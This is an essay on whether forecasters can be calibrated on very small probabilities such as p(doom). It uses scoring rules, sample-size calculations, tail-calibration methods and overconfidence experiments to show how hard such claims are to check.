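# Can anyone be calibrated on one-in-a-thousand claims about AI catastrophe?

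## What would it mean to be calibrated at one in a thousand?

People who argue over how cautious to be about artificial intelligence often cite p(doom), which Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) defines as a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, roughly human extinction or something about as final. They tend to use a small number to argue against expensive precautions and a large one to argue for them, and both arguments require the number to be roughly right. Axios also says there is no scientific way to determine the odds. If so, a very small number is as hard to justify as a very large one.

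In a study of 22 people by the Forecasting Research Institute, the sceptical participants put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12%, or about one in 830, and the concerned participants put it at 20%. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, sees a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

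Suppose two people advise a government. Ruth puts the chance that AI kills nearly everyone by 2100 at one in a thousand, and Omar puts it at one in a million. Both would sound fairly relaxed in conversation. But Ruth's number is a thousand times Omar's, and regulators of ordinary hazards treat numbers that far apart very differently.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates risks from work and industry, publishes its thresholds. In HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, a risk of death counts as "broadly acceptable" below about one in a million per person per year. The upper limit is one in a thousand a year for workers and one in ten thousand for members of the public. For a single industrial accident that kills 50 people or more, the limit is one in five thousand a year. Ruth's and Omar's figures cover about 74 years, so they need converting first. Spread evenly,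 Ruth's comes to one in 74,000 a year for each person alive, and Omar's to one in 74 million. Ruth's falls in the band that HSE calls tolerable, where whoever creates the risk has to keep it as low as is reasonably practicable. Omar's falls so far below the bottom line that HSE would usually ask for nothing more. (HSE drew these lines with factories and chemical works in mind, and they don't settle what to do about everyone dying at once.)

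The gap is just as wide in money. HSE valued the prevention of one death at about £1 million in 2001. In a country of 70 million people, Ruth's probability amounts to 70,000 expected deaths, so removing the risk would be worth £70 billion. Omar's amounts to 70 expected deaths and £70 million. Suppose a precaution would remove the risk completely for £7 billion. It is worth its cost only above a break-even probability of one in ten thousand, so Ruth would pay for it and Omar would not. HSE deliberately leans towards safety. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, which guides HSE's inspectors, allows a company near the "unacceptable" boundary to refuse a measure only if it costs at least ten times its benefit. With that tenfold bias, the break-even probability drops to one in 100,000, and Omar still would not pay.

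### A probability for something that happens once

AI has never killed nearly everyone, so there are no past cases to count and it is unclear what "one in a thousand" means here. One approach is to look for a reference class, a set of past cases whose frequency can stand in for the chance of the new one. This works well for house fires, but people disagree about which past cases are relevant to AI.

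The other answer goes back to the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, for whom a probability is a degree of belief in a statement whose truth nobody has yet established. On this view, as the psychologists Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, explain, no correct probability sits somewhere in reality for the belief to match. There is a practical way to find out what someone's degree of belief is. Offer Ruth a choice between a prize if the event happens and the same prize if she draws the one red ball from an urn of a thousand balls. If she doesn't mind which she gets, her probability is one in a thousand. (For extinction the prize has to be imaginary, since nobody would be around to collect it.)

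So Ruth and Omar both mean something definite, and both can be consistent, but the outcome can't settle which of them is right. Omar gave a probability of 99.9999% to reaching 2100 without a catastrophe, and Ruth gave it 99.9%. If there is no catastrophe, that favours Omar by a factor of only about 1.001, which is almost no evidence. A catastrophe would favour Ruth by a factor of a thousand, but it would not prove Omar's number wrong, because one-in-a-million events do sometimes happen.

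### Grading a set of claims

Calibration is a property of many claims taken together. Lichtenstein and colleagues call a judge calibrated if, over the long run and for each probability the judge uses, the share of statements that turn out true equals that probability. Of the statements you put at 80%, about 80% should be true. If only 70% are, you are overconfident, and if 95% are, you are underconfident. They point out that one false statement doesn't invalidate a 70% assessment. But if someone gives 70% to 10,000 independent statements and only 25 are true, that person is badly miscalibrated. By the same test, if Ruth gives a probability of one in a thousand to each of 20,000 events, about 20 should happen. If 200 happen, she is underestimating the probability of such events by about a factor of ten.

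A good result on this test doesn't show that any single probability is right. Suppose Ruth gives a probability of one in a thousand to each of 10,000 different events. Half of them are of a kind that never happens, and the other half are of a kind that happens twice in a thousand times. About ten will happen, as she predicted, so she will be well calibrated even though every one of her probabilities is wrong.

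Ruth lacks resolution in this example, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. Rain is a simpler case. In a town where it rains on 60 days out of 200, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. A better forecaster says 90% on 50 of the days, of which 45 turn out wet, and 10% on the other 150, of which 15 turn out wet. These forecasts are also calibrated, and they help people make that decision because they separate the days when rain is likely from the days when it is not.

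A scoring rule combines both qualities in one grade, assigned once the outcome is known. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. (Some papers double these numbers or flip the sign, and *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) does both, but neither change affects which forecast is judged better.) The log score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. With the sign reversed so that lower is again better, the same 70% forecast scores 0.36 if it rains and 1.20 if it doesn't.

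The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to split an average Brier score into parts. As Lichtenstein and colleagues set it out, the score equals the uncertainty in the events themselves, plus a penalty for bad calibration, minus a term that rewards resolution. In the rainy town the uncertainty is 0.3 times 0.7, or 0.21, and the calibration penalty is zero for both forecasters. The one who always says 30% has zero resolution and so scores 0.21. The better forecaster has a resolution of 0.12 and so scores 0.09.

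Both scores are strictly proper, which *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) defines to mean that a forecaster's expected penalty is lowest only when the stated probability equals the true one. Someone who believes there is a 70% chance of rain expects a Brier penalty of 0.21 for saying so and 0.25 for exaggerating to 90%. For rare events, though, honesty lowers the expected Brier penalty only slightly. If an event happens once in a thousand times, Ruth's answer has an expected Brier penalty of 0.000999 and Omar's has one of 0.001000, a difference of about one millionth. The log score separates them better, at 0.0079 against 0.0138, because its penalty grows without limit as the probability assigned to what happened shrinks towards zero.

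Some cruder rules score a forecast only by whether it falls on the correct side of a threshold. If the threshold is a break-even probability of one in ten thousand, forecasts of one in a thousand and one in two get the same score. Someone who only has to decide whether to take the £7 billion precaution may need no more accuracy than that.

### Quantities, intervals and tails

Many forecasts concern a quantity, such as how long a repair will take or how many people a disaster will kill. Forecasters can state these forecasts as quantiles. If a mechanic sees a 25% chance that a repair takes less than four hours, four hours is the mechanic's 25% quantile. If the 5% quantile is two hours and the 95% quantile is twelve, then two to twelve hours is a 90% credible interval, a range that should contain the true value nine times in ten. If 35 out of a hundred such repairs fall outside the stated range,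 the surprise rate is 35% instead of about 10%. The mechanic then shows interval overconfidence, which means that the ranges are too narrow for the stated confidence.

The tail is the part of the distribution beyond the twelve hours, where the rare and extreme cases are, such as a repair that takes a month because a part has to come from abroad. Two mechanics can agree on the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles and still differ by a factor of a thousand on the chance of a month-long job. After a hundred ordinary repairs, their employer would have almost no evidence about which of them is right.

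Scoring rules do not solve the employer's problem. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) discusses Brehmer and Strokorb's 2019 result that no proper scoring rule's expected score can reliably distinguish forecasts with different tails. Informally, mixing a tiny share of a much fatter-tailed distribution into a good forecast completely changes the forecast for extreme values, but can change the expected score by as little as you like. Comparing forecasts under several scoring rules at once might avoid the problem in principle. But the paper concludes that a rule that can only show whether a tail is right or wrong defeats the purpose of scoring, which is to rank imperfect forecasts.

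This also matters for yes-or-no claims, because each kind of forecast can be converted into the other. Lichtenstein and colleagues give the example of a question about Brazil's population, which one can always reword as the statement that the population exceeds 85 million. Similarly, saying that AI has a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 is a claim about the tail of a distribution, because it puts the 99.9% quantile of AI's death toll at a tenth of humanity.

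### One in a thousand is also 99.9%

To say that something has one chance in a thousand of happening is to be 99.9% sure that it won't. But "one in a thousand" sounds like a modest concession to people who worry about AI, while "I am 99.9% sure that AI will not do this" sounds like a claim that needs an argument. Omar is 99.9999% sure, which means giving it one chance in a million.

In the forum post *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith put the risk of such a disaster by 2070 at about 5%. A commenter replied that this meant being about 95% confident of no disaster, which seemed like "an awful lot of confidence". By that standard, Ruth's much lower estimate is far more open to the same objection.

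Restating a one-in-a-thousand probability as 99.9% confidence that the event won't happen makes it clear that whoever gives the estimate has to justify being almost certain. This can sometimes be done. People are rightly 99.9% sure that a given lottery ticket won't win the jackpot, because they know how the draw works and how many tickets there are. The restatement also makes it relevant how often people are wrong when they say they are almost certain, since each such error is a case where something they considered very unlikely turned out to be true.

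One participant in the online dialogue *Are extreme probabilities for P(doom) epistemically justifed?* accepts that very low numbers can be reasonable, but only if one's own reasoning is sound and has missed nothing big. Even a small chance of error can make a very low estimate untenable. Suppose Omar admits a 1% chance of a serious mistake in his thinking about AI, and a 1% chance of catastrophe given such a mistake. Together these imply at least a one-in-ten-thousand chance of catastrophe, a hundred times his official figure. Ruth can admit the same chances without raising her estimate.

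### Ranking, sizing and showing

"Being good at small probabilities" can mean three different things, and a person may have one of these abilities without the others.

The least demanding standard is to rank events correctly, giving the likelier of two unlikely events the higher number. Someone who says one in 100, one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 for three hazards whose real frequencies are a tenth of those numbers has still ranked them perfectly. This may be enough for deciding which hazard to look into first.

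A decision that depends on a break-even probability requires more than this, because the absolute size of the estimate has to be right. Nobody should expect great precision. HSE accepts that estimates of how often industrial accidents happen may be uncertain by a factor of ten or more, and it regulates anyway. An error of a factor of ten is also tolerable in the case of Ruth and Omar, whose estimates differ by a factor of a thousand.

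A forecaster may also need to show other people that the probability is about the right size. Governments need this from their advisers, and it is especially hard for AI catastrophe. The two people in the dialogue were arguing about whether to defer to superforecasters, people selected for top accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, who had given figures such as the 0.4% for extinction from AI in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. One objection was that nobody will ever settle a bet on extinction, so the winning move is to answer 0%. This holds under the Brier score, which gives a forecaster who says *p* a penalty of *p*² if humanity survives and (1 − *p*)² if it doesn't. In the second case nobody is left to apply the penalty, and without it 0% is the best answer whatever the forecaster believes. The reply was that these forecasters had no money at stake and their names weren't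 published, so they had little reason to game the score. That seems a fair reason to think they were sincere, but it leaves open whether sincere forecasters are accurate.

The sceptic also worried about track records. Superforecasters earned theirs on short-term questions in fairly well-understood fields, where ignoring rare disasters slightly improves a forecaster's score until one happens. The defender found it implausible that practice at forecasting would leave people worse at long-term questions than people with no practice. That may be right, but the effect the sceptic described is real. Suppose two forecasters answer the same 500 independent questions, each about a disaster with a true probability of one in a thousand. One correctly answers "one in a thousand" every time, and the other always answers "zero". There is a 61% chance that none of the disasters happens, in which case the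 forecaster who answered "zero" gets the better score.

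## How many forecasts would it take to check such a claim?

Five hundred questions about one-in-a-thousand disasters aren't enough to expose a forecaster who answers "zero" to all of them. How many would be enough depends on what the check has to establish. An upper limit on how often the disasters happen is the easiest thing to establish, and it takes the fewest questions when none of them happen.

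If events are independent and each has probability *p*, the chance that none of *n* events happens is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians rule out a value of *p* at the 95% level when that chance is 5% or less. Ruling out *p* = 1% takes 299 forecasts with no event, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. Ruling out one in a thousand takes 2,995, and one in a million takes about three million. After *n* forecasts with no event, the upper limit on *p* is about 3/*n*.

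People who monitor the safety of medicines call this the rule of three, and according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators require it for side effects that never appeared in a drug's trials. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of an inhaled painkiller, planned for 1,250 patients. If none of them had liver trouble, the researchers could be 95% confident that the true rate was below 2.4 per 1,000. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, concluded that self-driving cars would have to be test-driven for millions of miles, if not billions, to demonstrate their reliability. American roads see roughly one death per hundred million miles, so 300 million miles without a death would only show that a self-driving car's death rate is no worse than that.

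A clean record rules out rates above one in a thousand, but it can't distinguish a rate of one in a thousand from one in a million. If Ruth's one in a thousand is exactly right, about three of her 3,000 events should happen, so she probably won't get a clean record. A single event raises her upper limit to about 1.6 in a thousand, and she then needs about 4,700 questions in total to bring it back down to one in a thousand.

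The chance that the rate is below the limit also depends on what one believed beforehand, so "95% confident" does not mean that this chance is 95%. *Bayesian estimation of probabilities of default for low default portfolios* (Tasche, 2011) showed that, for independent events, the confidence level and the chance agree if one starts from a belief slightly more pessimistic than treating every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. That is a strange starting belief about disasters. Omar, who thinks he has good reasons for one in a million, will hardly change his mind after 3,000 clean forecasts, and the data give him no reason to.

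### Measuring a rate, or choosing between two

Measuring a small rate takes more forecasts than bounding it. When events are rare and independent, the number that happen typically differs from the expected number by about the square root of the expected number. With 16 expected events, the standard error is 4, or 25%. At a probability of one in a thousand, it takes 16,000 forecasts to expect 16 events. Even then, a count of exactly 16 gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.6 to 1.6 in a thousand. Reducing the standard error to 10% takes 100 expected events, or 100,000 forecasts. At a probability of one in ten, about 150 forecasts are enough for a standard error of 25%.

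Choosing between two very different rates takes far fewer forecasts. Suppose Ruth and Omar answer the same 3,000 questions, and she says one in a thousand every time while he says one in a million. The chance that at least one of the events happens is 95% if she is right and 0.3% if he is. A single event would therefore almost settle the argument in her favour, and no events would be fairly strong evidence for him. Telling one in a thousand from one in a hundred takes only about 650 questions. The lower figure gets the better log score if two or fewer of the events happen, and choosing the figure with the better score gives the wrong answer less than 5% of the time, whichever figure is true.

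*Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, a simulation written for the forecasting site Metaculus, describes 100 questions as rather a lot for a typical tournament. Ruth and Omar would need thirty tournaments of that size, made up entirely of questions about extremely unlikely events. Even ordinary comparisons are noisy. The simulation compared one forecaster who always knew the true probability with another whose answers were off by 6.5 percentage points on average. After 50 questions, the worse forecaster was still ahead about 24% of the time.

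### Correlated outcomes

All these numbers assume independent events, but rare disasters often cluster. Banks face this problem when they estimate default rates for groups of borrowers that have gone years without a default. In *Estimating Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios*, Pluto and Tasche (2005) considered 300 borrowers, none of whom had defaulted. If defaults are independent, the 95% upper limit on the default rate is 0.99%. The limit rose to 2.78% when they assumed that every borrower's fortunes depend partly on a shared factor, such as the state of the economy, with a correlation of 12%. It rose because a year without defaults may then reflect good conditions rather than safe borrowers. About 106 independent borrowers would have given the same limit, so a fairly weak correlation reduced the effective sample size by nearly two thirds.

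If questions fall into equal groups of *m*, and outcomes in the same group have a correlation of *r*, then *n* questions provide about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*) independent ones. For example, 3,000 questions in 30 groups of 100, with a correlation of 0.1, are equivalent to about 275 independent questions, which is too few to rule out even a rate of 1%.

The same thing happens when researchers test language models. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller 2024) examines a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. Allowing for the shared passages tripled the standard error, so the test gave about as much information as 1,000 independent questions. Collecting thousands of rare-event forecasts quickly can lead to the same problem. If someone forecasts whether each of a thousand banks will fail this year, the outcomes will depend largely on whether there is a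 financial crisis, so the forecasts will provide far fewer than a thousand independent tests.

### A hundred million forecasts, or a trillion

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) arrived at far larger numbers than any of these in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who each forecast a different set of events. In both sets, the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F knows every true probability and states it. G knows them too but, out of slight caution, never goes below 1%, even for an event with a true probability of one in a million.

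F is the better forecaster, but Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that each forecaster would have to make on the order of a hundred million forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of the better log score. With the Brier score, it would take on the order of a trillion. They conclude that if a forecaster systematically overestimates tail risks, nobody can detect it from the track record.

A footnote gives the reasoning. G's floor, ε, is 0.01 here. F and G differ only on events with a true probability below ε, which make up a share ε of the total. On those events, G's expected penalty is worse than F's by an amount proportional to ε under the log score and ε² under the Brier score. Averaged over all events, the gap shrinks by another factor of ε, to roughly ε² for the log score and ε³ for the Brier score. Each forecaster's score also has a variance of about 0.1 from event to event, mostly because of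 luck on ordinary events. After *N* forecasts, the luck in the average score has a standard deviation of about √(0.1/*N*), and F's lead shows only once this is much smaller than the gap. So *N* has to grow like 1/ε⁴ for the log score and 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score. With ε at 0.01, 1/ε⁴ is a hundred million and 1/ε⁶ is a trillion.

This estimate is right for the chosen set-up, though if anything too low, because the footnote leaves out the constants. The exact gaps are ε²/4 for the log score and ε³/3 for the Brier score, and the exact variances are 0.25 and 0.04 respectively. With these values, the check takes about two billion forecasts with the log score and two trillion with the Brier score.

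### Giving both forecasters the same questions

This set-up is weak because F and G answer different questions, so nearly all of the noise comes from events on which they would have agreed. F might lose because more of F's 70% events failed to happen. If both answered the same questions, they would get identical penalties on every event they put at 1% or above, and this noise would cancel out.

This is a standard technique in statistics. Miller notes, for language models, that the variance of the difference between two average scores is the sum of their variances minus twice their covariance. Comparing two models on the same questions therefore reduces the variance whenever they tend to find the same questions hard. With equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, using the same questions removes half of the variance. F's and G's scores are almost perfectly correlated, so it removes almost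 all of it.

The sum is short enough to do in full. Take an event with a true probability *p* below ε, and compare log scores.

- If the event doesn't happen, which has probability 1 − *p*, G's penalty is larger than F's by about ε − *p*.
- If it does happen, which has probability *p*, G's penalty is smaller than F's by the logarithm of ε/*p*.

Averaged over values of *p* spread evenly from 0 to ε, F's expected lead per question is ε/4, and the variance of that lead is also about ε/4. With ε at 0.01, both are 0.0025. For a 95% chance of being ahead, F's expected total lead must be 1.645 times its standard deviation. The number of questions needed is therefore 1.645² times the variance per question, divided by the square of the expected lead per question, which is 2.7 × 0.0025 / 0.0025², or about 1,100.

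For the Brier score, the expected lead is ε²/3 and its variance is about ε³/3, which gives about 800 questions. Both counts include only events with a true probability below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, only one question in a hundred falls below 1%, and both counts go up a hundredfold.

| Questions needed for a 95% chance that F outscores G | Log score | Brier score |
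|---|---|---|
| Different questions for each, true probabilities from 0 to 1 | 2 billion | 2 trillion |
| Same questions, true probabilities from 0 to 1 | 110,000 | 80,000 |
| Same questions, all with true probabilities below 1% | 1,100 | 800 |

The last two rows slightly understate the number of questions needed. Only four or five of the rare events happen at those sample sizes, and the bell curve behind the 1.645 figure fits so few events only roughly. A more careful calculation gives F about a 93% chance of being ahead. Reaching 95% takes roughly a quarter more questions, which hardly matters next to a factor of a billion.

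So G's caution is detectable, and the main difficulty is asking enough questions about rare events. A tournament organiser can find the right questions without knowing the true probabilities, by keeping those on which G says 1% and F says less. The organiser should choose them by the forecasts rather than the outcomes, because looking back only at the disasters that happened rewards whoever always predicts disaster.

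The number of rare-event questions needed grows in proportion to 1/ε. If G's floor were one in a thousand, it would take about 11,000 questions, all about events less likely than that. With a floor of one in a million, it would take about 11 million, which is again too many to be practical. The comparison also shows only which of two forecasters is closer to the truth, so F could beat G and still be wrong by a factor of five. Narayanan and Kapoor's pessimism seems about right for forecasters' current track records, which come mostly from different questions, few of them about very unlikely events. A tournament designed for the purpose could do much better.

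### Why a good score can hide a bad tail

Forecasts of quantities have the further problem that the mechanics' employer ran into, which is that a good score on ordinary outcomes doesn't vouch for the extreme ones. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, proved this for every proper scoring rule by working out how little a wrong tail can cost. If a forecast is nearly all truth, with a small share λ of a heavier-tailed rival mixed in, its expected penalty exceeds the best possible one by at most λ/(1 − λ) times a fixed number. (The number is what one would lose by forecasting the truth in a world where the rival was right.)

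Suppose the chance that a garage repair lasts more than *t* days is e⁻ᵗ. A forecast that matches this distribution gives a repair of over 30 days a probability of about one in ten trillion. A second forecast gives a weight of one in a million to a distribution in which the chance of exceeding *t* days is 1/*t*², and the remaining weight to the first distribution. Its probability for a repair of over 30 days is about one in 900 million, or 12,000 times as high. Yet the expected log scores of the two forecasts differ by at most slightly more than a millionth.

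Scoring rules that give extra weight to extreme outcomes don't solve this problem, because they are still proper and so the theorem covers them too. Asking forecasters for a number that describes the tail, such as the largest possible loss, doesn't work either. Brehmer and Strokorb show that no scoring method ensures the honest answer is always the single best one.

Yes-or-no claims can still be scored despite the theorem. The probability of passing a fixed line, such as the death of a tenth of humanity, is an ordinary probability, and the Brier and log scores can grade it given enough cases. Brehmer and Strokorb note that users often want something less extreme than the far tail, such as a high quantile, and that scoring works better there. Their result does rule out using a forecaster's good score on everyday outcomes as grounds for trusting them on the extremes.

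### Checking the tail directly

Since 2024, statisticians have been developing an alternative to the scores that tests whether the extreme part of a forecast is calibrated. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* sets out two checks, which rainfall illustrates well.

The first is about how often extremes occur. For a high threshold, such as 15 mm of rain in a day, the probabilities that the forecasts gave to exceeding it should add up to roughly the number of days that exceed it. If they add up to 300 and the rain passes 15 mm on 400 days, the forecasts understate the risk by a quarter.

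The second check tests severity, using only the days when rainfall passed the threshold. For each of these days, the forecast implies a distribution of how far past 15 mm the rain would go, and a tenth of the actual amounts should land in the top tenth of their distributions. A forecast needs to pass both checks, because it can get the severity right even if it halves every probability in the tail, and it can get the number of extreme days right but be very wrong about how extreme they are.

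Taleb (2019) complains in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* that a yes-or-no record leaves out severity. If losses follow the heavy-tailed pattern behind the saying that 20% of people own 80% of the land, the expected loss from passing a high threshold is about seven times the product of the threshold and the probability of passing it. For AI the multiple is limited, because a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity can get at most ten times worse.

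*Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* applies both checks to 81,548 one-day rain forecasts for 112 weather stations in central Europe. Two of the methods in its comparison correct the raw forecasts in the same way but assume different shapes for the distribution. The one whose average score was about 1% better was badly wrong about heavy rain, while the other did well on most of the tail checks. Choosing between them by average score would therefore have meant using the worse method for flood warnings.

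Later work has used the idea. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) adds a penalty for a miscalibrated tail during training, and *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026) runs the two checks on forecasts of record-breaking heat.

Checking tail calibration still requires a lot of data. In theory, a forecast is tail calibrated only if it passes as the threshold approaches the most extreme value possible, and no real dataset goes that far. The highest threshold in the rain study was roughly the 99.5% quantile, which leaves about 400 of the 81,548 cases. The 99.9% quantile would leave about 80, and a one-in-a-million threshold would most likely leave none. Even the 400 cases provide less evidence than 400 independent ones would, because one storm can soak dozens of stations on the same day.

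### One question, one outcome

Every method so far needs outcomes, and the question of whether AI will kill most of humanity by 2100 has none yet and can never have more than one. If people reach 2100 safely, the formula for a clean record, with *n* = 1, rules out only probabilities above 95% at the 95% level. That outcome would be consistent with the forecasts of Ruth, Omar and nearly everyone else who worries about AI.

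More forecasters would not help, because even a thousand people answering the question would share a single outcome, which is the extreme case of correlation. Splitting the question into 74 yearly ones would not help either. Suppose that the risk is the same every year and that the years are independent, which is generous, since the AI of 2090 may have little in common with today's. Then 74 years without a catastrophe would rule out only annual risks above about 4%. Over 74 years, an annual risk of 4% adds up to a 95% chance of catastrophe, so this is the same limit as before.

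Smaller AI disasters, such as accidents that kill a hundred people, may one day supply more cases. But using them to estimate the chance that most of humanity dies would mean extrapolating far into the tail of the distribution, where a good record on ordinary outcomes gives no assurance of accuracy. The remaining option is to test forecasters on other kinds of rare events. With 3,000 well-chosen questions about bank failures, storms and epidemics, Ruth could show that her one-in-a-thousand forecasts are calibrated on those subjects. That would not show that she is calibrated about AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the skill would carry over to something so unlike anything people have forecast before.

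## How often are people wrong when they are almost certain?

When Ruth gives an event a one in a thousand chance, she is 99.9% sure it won't happen. Nobody has asked her about 3,000 unlikely events and counted how many happened, but psychologists have often tested people who say they are about that sure of something. Most of these tests used questions with known answers. The people tested were wrong far more often than once in a thousand.

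### Odds of a thousand to one

Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published the best-known experiments in 1977. Their subjects were paid volunteers, most of whom had answered an advertisement in a student newspaper. In the first experiment, which the psychologist Scott Plous recounts in *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, the volunteers answered general-knowledge questions, such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Between 70% and 85% of the answers they called 100% certain were right.

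A scale that ends at 100% is poorly suited to studying extreme confidence, because someone who is 99.6% sure may round up. The second experiment therefore used odds. For each of more than a hundred pairs of causes of death, such as leukaemia and drowning, subjects picked the one that kills more Americans and stated the odds that they were right. Odds of 3:1 correspond to 75%, and odds of 1,000:1 to 99.9%. Up to about 3:1, the stated odds matched subjects' accuracy fairly well. Beyond that, accuracy barely rose as the odds increased. At 100:1, subjects were right 73% of the time.

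Two changes to the experiment did little to reduce overconfidence. Subjects may not have understood odds, so the third experiment began with a 20-minute lecture on how odds relate to probabilities, and subjects got a chart for converting one into the other. The questions about causes of death may also have been misleading, since people tend to overestimate the rare and dramatic ones, so the fourth experiment went back to general knowledge. Answers given odds of 1,000:1 should have been right 99.9% of the time, but they were right 81% of the time in the second experiment, 84% in the third and 88% in the fourth. At a million to one, people were right 90% to 96% of the time.

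When people gave odds of 1,000 to 1 that they were right, they were wrong 12% to 19% of the time, which is 120 to 190 times as often as those odds imply. At a million to one, they were wrong 4% to 10% of the time, at least 40,000 times as often as the odds imply. People were wrong less often when they gave the higher odds, but their error rate fell by far less than a factor of a thousand.

The volunteers may also have given extreme odds carelessly because they had nothing at stake. To check, the experimenters asked 42 people whether they would bet on the answers to which they had given odds of 50:1 or better. Thirty-nine agreed, and together they would have lost more than $140. The experimenters then played the bets with 13 of 19 people in another group, the ones who agreed to take part. These 13 were wrong on 12% of the answers they had rated at 50:1 or better, when they should have been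 wrong on at most 2%. Each would have lost between $1 and $11 if the experimenters had collected the money.

### Unfair questions and noisy answers

One reply to these results is that the questions were unfair. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, argued that people judge their own knowledge well as long as the questions are a fair sample of the things they know about. A German asked which of two cities is larger might pick the one with a football team in the top division if the other doesn't have one. Among large West German cities in 1988/89, this clue pointed to the larger city 91% of the time. Someone who has learned this pattern will be about 91% confident, and will be right about 91% of the time if the pairs of cities are drawn at random. But quiz writers like questions for which the obvious clue fails. For example, nearly everyone wrongly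 says that New York is farther north than Rome.

In one test, 80 students in Konstanz answered 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study and 300 questions that paired up 25 cities drawn at random from the 65 largest in West Germany. On the general-knowledge questions, their average confidence was 66.7%, but only 52.9% of their answers were right. On the city questions, their average confidence was 70.8% and 71.7% of their answers were right, so the average overconfidence had disappeared. It returned when the researchers looked only at 50 city pairs that were as hard as the general-knowledge questions, which suggests that it came from how the questions were selected and had little to do with the subject matter.

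This reply works well for average confidence but much less well at the top of the scale. When students said they were absolutely certain, they were right 72.4% of the time on the quiz questions and 90.8% of the time on the random city pairs. Fair sampling therefore cut the error rate from about 28% to 9%, which is still one in eleven. Gigerenzer and colleagues plausibly suggest that the remaining errors come from false memories. People don't weigh up clues when they think they remember the answer, so they can be completely confident in a false memory.

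The students had a better idea of their error rate than their 100% answers implied. After the last question, the researchers asked them what share of those answers was right. They guessed 93% on average, and the true figure over both sets of questions was 88.8%. Asking Ruth how often she has been wrong about things she called one in a thousand may therefore be more useful than asking her again how sure she is about AI.

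The other reply is that random errors in stating one's confidence will produce overconfidence at the high end of the scale, and underconfidence at the low end, without any bias. An answer given with very high confidence is more likely than most to be one where the error was upwards, which statisticians call regression to the mean. The random city pairs showed this pattern. People were somewhat underconfident at the low end and overconfident at the high end, and the two cancelled out.

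Occasional slips in stating confidence can greatly raise the error rate among near-certain claims. Suppose Ruth is 90% sure of 9,000 statements and 99.9% sure of another 1,000, and exactly those proportions are true. But in 2% of the 90% cases, she slips and says 99.9%. That adds 180 statements to the 99.9% group, 18 of them false. The original thousand contain one false statement, so 19 of the 1,180 are now false. That is 1.6%, sixteen times the error rate she claims. The excess comes from random slips rather than a bias towards overconfidence, but it misleads a government that relies on her one-in-a-thousand figures just as much.

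The 1977 results also carry over only partly to rare events. Someone who gives a house fire one chance in a thousand because insurers' records show that rate will be about right, even if they do badly on quizzes. The error rates of 12% to 19% apply when people are almost certain on the basis of memory and reasoning, without a count of past cases. Confidence about AI catastrophe is mostly of that kind.

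### Intervals that should almost never miss

Quantities allow a more direct test, because people can state their 0.1% and 99.9% quantiles. Alpert and Raiffa ran such a test in *A progress report on the training of probability assessors*, written in 1969 and published in 1982. Their subjects were Harvard students who already knew the basics of decision analysis. Each student gave five quantiles for each of ten quantities, such as the share of respondents who preferred bourbon to Scotch. Everyone gave the 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles, but the two outer quantiles differed between subgroups.

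One subgroup gave 1% and 99% quantiles, so 2% of the true values should have fallen outside their intervals. Lichtenstein and colleagues report in their review that 46% did. Another subgroup gave 0.1% and 99.9% quantiles for 500 quantities in total. About 200 true values fell outside these intervals, when only one should have. The students who had to name the minimum and maximum *possible* values did no better, with 47% of true values falling outside their ranges.

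Those 200 misses are not independent, because everyone answered the same ten questions and one obscure question can make a whole class miss. On the two questions about the students' own preferences, the surprise rate across the subgroups was only 17%. But other researchers got similar overall results with other questions. Plous gives an average surprise rate of 32% for 98% intervals, over nearly 15,000 judgments. The table shows some of the results that Lichtenstein and colleagues collected.

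| Who gave the intervals | Surprise rate if calibrated | Actual surprise rate |
|---|---|---|
| Harvard students, 1% and 99% quantiles | 2% | 46% |
| Harvard students, 0.1% and 99.9% quantiles | 0.2% | 40% |
| Harvard business students, before and after feedback | 2% | 39%, then 23% |
| Harvard students from other departments, before and after feedback | 2% | 21%, then 9% |
| Graduate students told to check their middle ranges | 2% | 47% |
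| People given years of past data | 2% | 42% |
| University students, first and fourth day of training | 2% | 39%, then 12% |
| Weather forecasters on the next day's high, two studies | 25% | 27% and 21% |

The graduate students had instructions to check that the range between their 25% and 75% quantiles held half of the probability. Most of those who checked decided the range was too wide and narrowed it. The people with past data forecast quantities such as the consumer price index for December 1970, with the quarterly figures since 1962 in front of them. For 11 of the 14 questions, they could have avoided every surprise by copying the lowest and highest past values. They must have put a lot of weight on their own ideas about what would happen next.

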